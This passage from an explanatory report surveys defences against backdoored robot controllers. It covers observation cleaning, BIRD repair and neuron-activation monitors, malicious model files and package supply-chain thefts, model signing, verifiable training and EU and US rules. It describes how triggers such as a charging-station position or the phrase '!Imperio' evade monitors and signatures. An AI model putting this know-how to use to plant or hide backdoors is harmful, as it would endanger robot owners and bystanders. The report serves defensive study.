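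Bharti and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let λᵢ be the variance of the clean observations in direction *i*, sorted from largest to smallest, and let the method keep the first *d* of *D* directions. With high probability, the cleaned policy's return is below the best possible return by at most

*L*/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{*d*+1} + … + λ_*D*) + ε

where γ is the discount factor and *L* limits how sharply the policy's choices can change with its input. The first term is the cost of discarding directions in which clean observations do vary a little. The second, ε, shrinks as the number of clean samples grows.

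The first term can easily be too large for the guarantee to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can collect more than 100 points, but 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. Unless *L* times the square root is below 0.01, the first term is at least 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a loss of all 100 points. The guarantee is most useful when clean observations don't vary at all in the discarded directions, as with the unused byte in Boxing.

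The guarantee also assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the directions the method discards. The wheeled robot's trigger doesn't, because it is an ordinary position on the floor. All five of the robot's inputs vary in normal driving, so the method would keep them all and pass the trigger on unchanged.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) uses the same approach for agents that manage mobile phone networks. Eight clean episodes were enough to restore their full performance.

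### Repairing the policy before use

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a clean environment to repair the policy before it is deployed. Attacks that tamper with rewards also make the agent overestimate future reward when the trigger is present. BIRD searches for a pattern that raises these estimates, then adds it to the agent's observations and measures the real reward. If the reward drops sharply, BIRD treats the policy as backdoored. It then resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the pattern and retrains the policy with the pattern present.

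The researchers compared BIRD with Bharti and colleagues' cleaning method on four Atari games. Each cell gives the average score without the trigger, then with it.

| Game | No defence | Cleaned observations | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 / 8 | 142 / 140 | 320 / 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 / 19 | 238 / 325 | 529 / 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 / 150 | 4,941 / 6,180 | 13,389 / 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 / 146 | 932 / 853 | 1,741 / 1,686 |

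Cleaning the observations removed most of the trigger's effect, but scores without the trigger fell to between 37% and 54% of normal. Chen, Guo and colleagues suspect that cleaning also distorts harmless observations. Bharti and colleagues got much better results with their own method on Breakout, so the loss may depend on the settings. Retraining in the clean game without a restored trigger hardly helped, and the Breakout score with the trigger was only 10.6.

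BIRD was less reliable at detecting backdoors in some two-player games. For each attack, the researchers tested it on five backdoored policies and five clean ones. In one game, its F1 score, which reflects both missed backdoors and false alarms, was 0.667, the same as if it had flagged all ten policies. All of these tests used games or simulations.

### Watching the network's internal signals

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, leave the policy unchanged and monitor its neurons. They tested this on a backdoored agent in a version of LavaWorld, where the trigger was again a cross of lava squares. They recorded the normal activation range of each of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes. The monitor raises an alarm when too many neurons are outside their range at once. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger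 and raised false alarms in 3% of those without one.

Those figures come from the best of nine ways of setting the normal range, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds. An owner has no triggered episodes to find the best setting with, so the monitor might do worse in use. Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm could start a fallback, such as handing control of a car to a human driver. The monitor would then act as the switch in a Simplex system.

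Yu and colleagues' monitor, BehaviorGuard, chooses the fallback action itself. It compares the probability of each possible action with the average from clean runs. If the difference stays too large for several consecutive steps, it can replace the policy's action with the most common one at the same time step in those runs. This may work in a game that always starts the same way, but it could be dangerous on a robot. The usual command at step 40 might be to drive forward, and this time somebody might be standing in the way. A safety filter would still have to check the replacement. The method also needs a short list of possible actions, which a controller with continuous wheel speeds doesn't have.

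Later work has found weaknesses in several of these defences against backdoors, and all rely on data or an environment that the owner can trust to be clean. Bharti and colleagues suggest test-driving a downloaded car policy for a few days in an enclosed facility. This works for a trigger that somebody has to bring, such as a sticker. The wheeled robot's trigger is at its charging station, so if the clean runs include charging, a monitor will learn the triggered behaviour as normal. If the runs exclude charging, the monitor may raise a false alarm whenever an untampered robot docks.

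## Signatures, training records and legal duties

Filters and monitors act on a controller that is already running. An owner can also try to keep a tampered controller off the robot by checking its provenance, the record of where the model and its data came from and who changed them. Most tools for this come from ordinary software security, and the attacks found outside the laboratory are also ordinary software attacks.

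### Malicious files, packages and robot software

Loading a model file can run a program. Python's pickle format, for example, stores instructions for rebuilding the model alongside its weights, and an attacker can add other instructions. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms in the spring of 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it, and had been downloaded 108 times when the scan caught it three days after the upload. Four existing scanners each caught between 29% and 93% of the 41.

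Ali and Case's tool runs each model in an isolated process and records its system calls, such as those that open a file or a network connection. This works well against malicious code, but it cannot detect a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored wheel controller makes the same system calls as a clean one.

A security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found only five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the largest campaign hid a Windows program after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. The attackers also changed the template that frames each request, so that the model's answers began with a command to extract and start the program. Users still had to run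 that command themselves (*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, 2026).

The first scan found one malicious model in about 2,600 on Hugging Face, and the second found one in about 650,000. The rates probably differ because the scans looked for different kinds of attack. Neither scan looked for learned triggers.

Attackers have also tampered with the software that people use to train and run models. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, stole passwords and access keys, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026). A month later, two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a training library, were used for the same kind of theft. Its maker told users to replace every key and rebuild the affected machines, in an advisory that the vulnerability database OSV republished as *PYSEC-2026-508*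 (2026). An intruder with a stolen key might be able to replace a laboratory's training data or its finished controllers.

LeRobot, the platform with the shared collection of robot recordings, had a security flaw that OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) rates 9.3 out of 10 for severity. LeRobot's software can run a policy on a separate server, which receives the robot's observations and sends back actions. In versions up to 0.5.1, anyone who could reach this connection over the network could run their own code on the server or the robot's computer without logging in, according to the US vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026). Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists only versions before 0.6.0 as affected, which suggests that 0.6.0 fixed the flaw.

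*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a similar flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. All the robots shared one encryption key, so anyone nearby who knew it could take full control of a robot's computer. A companion study, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), was more favourable and gave the G1's security a B+. It found a fixed key in one of the robot's two layers of encryption but could not break the other, which is tied to the hardware.

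In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack on the G1, this time reaching the computer that runs its movement. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a hacked G1 could pass the attack on to the next G1 in range, though Laflamme tested this only on two robots in one room. Firmware released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked whether it does.

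An intruder with this much control could overwrite a learned controller, and a later fix to the Bluetooth software might leave the intruder's version in place. The intruder could also drive the robot directly, without replacing the controller.

Security flaws in robots are common. *Modern Robotics* describes a new public database with 255 records of flaws specific to robots. Of these, 167 could let someone attack a robot over a network without logging in. Only 127 had a confirmed fix. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds that security varies widely between makers of four-legged robots, and at least one commercial platform has no published independent audit.

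### No known backdoor in a working robot

There seems to be no documented case of anyone planting a malicious learned controller in a deployed robot, which is some evidence that such attacks are rare. This makes sense because an attacker who can exploit an open network connection has little need to poison a dataset and wait for a trigger.

It is much weaker evidence that no such attack has happened. Crash investigators would normally check the logs, sensors and brakes, and few have the tools to examine the weights. An owner who saw the wheeled robot stop short of its charger would probably call a technician. If reinstalling an older controller fixed the problem, nobody would have a reason to look further.

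### What a signature proves

A model often consists of many files. The signer computes a hash of each one, a short number that will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file does. The signer then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The buyer checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, recommends checking after the download and ideally again just before loading the model.

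If the signature on the controller files is valid, the buyer knows that someone with the signing key signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since. Neither a repository operator nor an intruder in the update channel could then swap the controller unnoticed. However, the buyer has to decide in advance whose signature to accept, because an impostor can upload a tampered model under a nearly identical name and sign it validly under the impostor's own identity.

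Private keys can leak, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends certificates that last only long enough to sign one model. Each certificate is tied to the login of a developer or a training system, and a public log records its use. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry in that log.

A valid signature is not evidence that the signer trained the model honestly. The trainer in *BadNets* could have signed the backdoored traffic-sign network, and the customer's signature check would have succeeded. CoSAI warns that an insider could also alter a model after training but before signing. In its view, a signature makes someone accountable for a claim, and buyers can stop trusting a signer whose claim turns out to be false. Holding a signer accountable for a backdoor requires someone to find it and show that it was not an accidental flaw.

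Some large distributors already sign models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full release of free signing software in April 2025 (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 is signed, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to check a signature. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has integrated the same standard. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many robot makers sign their learned controllers or how many robots reject unsigned ones.

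### Lists of parts and records of how someone built them

A bill of materials lists a product's components with their versions and suppliers. For a robot controller, it could include the base model, the datasets, the simulator and the software packages. An owner with such a list could have searched it for versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 within minutes when news of the PyTorch Lightning theft came out. The list does not show whether a component is safe, and it can include only what suppliers disclose. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face that found only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

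A build attestation is a signed statement that a particular process produced a file from particular inputs. In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, in two rounds. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from PyPI, the site that distributed the package, explains that the first round came through the project's own automated build system, after the attackers corrupted temporary files that the system reused. The attestations for these versions were genuine and correctly recorded that the project's own system had built the malicious code.

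In the second round, the attackers used an old access key to upload files directly. These versions had no attestation, so a tool that required one would have rejected them. The versions from the first round would have passed, but their attestations helped investigators rule out a stolen key and look for the problem in the source code or the build.

A supplier could make the same kind of statement about a model by naming the training program and data. Sigstore describes trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step, so a buyer today is more likely to get a signed model than a signed account of how it was trained.

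### Signed weights and converted files

Robots often run a quantized copy of a model. Quantization changes the file's hash, so the original signature is not valid for any quantized copy, whether or not an attacker made it. Whoever quantizes the model can sign the copy, but someone dishonest can sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and compare the results. They looked at 198 of the most-downloaded quantized-model repositories on Hugging Face, which mostly contain language models. None recorded the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings, so an outsider could not repeat any of the conversions from the record alone.

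They tried to reproduce files from four of these repositories anyway. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After they supplied a missing arithmetic setting and, in some cases, the missing number of bits for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched exactly on a common type of desktop processor and five of eight matched on another type. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform they tested and hardly affected quality.

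Exact matching matters because a check that allows for harmless differences can also miss tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, if spread evenly, could go undetected among the normal differences between computers. In a model the size of OpenVLA, that would be about 14 million weights. Editing six parameters was enough to plant a backdoor in the small digit classifier described earlier.

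Repeating the conversion would expose tampering by the converter. It would not expose a backdoor already in the original weights, or weights that an attacker designed to misbehave after quantization, because a correct conversion would reproduce the same harmful file exactly.

### Verifying the training itself

An auditor can check training directly by repeating it with the same program, data and random numbers. The result may still differ slightly, because different graphics cards add numbers in different orders. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this by training with extra precision, rounding the results and recording which way they rounded values close to a rounding boundary. Different types of card then produced identical weights. The largest model they tested, GPT-2, had 117 million parameters, about a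 sixtieth as many as OpenVLA. The auditor also has to pay for a second full training run.

Checking samples of a training run takes less computation than repeating the whole run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the trainer regularly save the weights and record the data used between saves. An auditor picks some of these intervals, retrains from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that this leads to the next saved copy. For OpenVLA, each copy of the weights takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so 100 copies take 1.4 TB. Restarting the training exactly also requires storing other values.

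Sampling can miss a short piece of tampering. If the trainer cheated in one of 100 intervals and the auditor repeats ten at random, the chance of catching it is 10%. A 95% chance requires repeating 95 of them. The auditor also has to tolerate small differences between the recorded and repeated results, and later researchers exploited this to forge acceptable records with less work than honest training takes.

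Secure hardware avoids the repetition. Some processors and graphics cards can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement recording which program ran on which data. The slowdown is often small when most of the work stays on the card, and larger when data moves on and off it. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, fully fine-tuning OpenVLA takes about 112 GB of memory, so the protection would have to span at least two 80 GB cards. The buyer must also trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from protected processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

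A cryptographic proof of training requires no trust in the hardware. The trainer publishes a fingerprint of the data and the weights, then proves, without revealing either, that each update followed the agreed rule. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) tested their system, Kaizen, on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof was 1.63 MB and took 130 milliseconds to check, but producing it took 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Another system, zkDL, needed less than a second per step for a simpler network of the same size, though it proves the steps differently.

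Both test networks are about 700 times smaller than OpenVLA. The wheeled robot's controller is 100 times smaller than either, so a proof of its training should be feasible, though nobody seems to have made one.

All four methods check that the agreed program ran on the agreed data. Suppose an auditor repeats Bühler and Schutera's training on 320 clean episodes and three poisoned ones. The auditor gets the same weights as the trainer, and the arm still fails when an instruction contains "!Imperio". A cryptographic proof would likewise confirm only that the training ran correctly on all 323 episodes.

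| Tampering | Trainer's signature | Verified training |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the file after signing | Exposed | Exposed |
| The trainer secretly changes the agreed program | Missed | Exposed |
| A contributor poisons the recordings | Missed | Missed |
| A publisher tampers with the simulator | Missed | Missed |
| A converter alters the quantized copy | Missed | Missed, unless someone also verifies the conversion |

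Training records become useful once someone discovers poisoned data. If a hash links each model to its exact dataset, owners can find every controller trained on the poisoned episodes and retrain it without them. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all its outside data and models, and recommend provenance checks, filters and continuous monitoring.

### Duties under European law

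Three EU laws affect many robot makers.

| Law | Main dates | Most relevant duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Manage software flaws and keep a bill of materials |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Prevent malicious interference from making a machine dangerous |
| AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Protect high-risk systems against data and model poisoning |

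The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, but not medical devices or cars, which have their own rules. Makers must already report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also take care when choosing outside components, provide security updates and keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies. This list does not have to include every recording used in training, but it is unclear whether it must include a file of learned weights, because the Act defines software as computer code.

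The Machinery Regulation deals more directly with physical harm. HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク*, a Japanese news report, summarises its central requirement that a machine's control system must not create a hazard when a malicious outsider interferes with it. Makers must also protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and the machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely. An outside body must assess certain safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. A learned controller behind a separate safety system may not count as such a component.

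Article 15 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data and pretrained components. This wording covers both poisoned demonstrations and backdoored base models.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start in December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Not every robot is high-risk, so some makers will have no duty under Article 15.

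Libero's *Robot umanoidi cinesi nelle aziende europee* describes an unclear division of responsibility between a robot's foreign maker, the local firm that installs it and the business that uses it. It advises businesses to require traceable updates in their contracts. A business could ask for signed controllers in the same clause.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no comparable general law for robots, and its workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for them. Some industries have their own rules. Makers of internet-connected medical devices, which include some surgical robots, must give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials when they apply for approval. A Commerce Department rule bans certain automated-driving software from suppliers linked to China or Russia, starting with cars of model year 2027. The ban depends on who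 supplied the software, so it does not cover backdoors in software from other suppliers.

None of these European or American rules expressly requires anyone to examine a controller's weights for a backdoor. Article 15 comes closest, but a maker could argue that careful data sourcing and testing are enough. A duty to check the weights would be hard to enforce for a large VLA, because no available method can show that such a model has no backdoor. A regulator could more realistically require a proof that a small controller obeys a speed limit, in addition to the independent stop functions that machinery rules already require.
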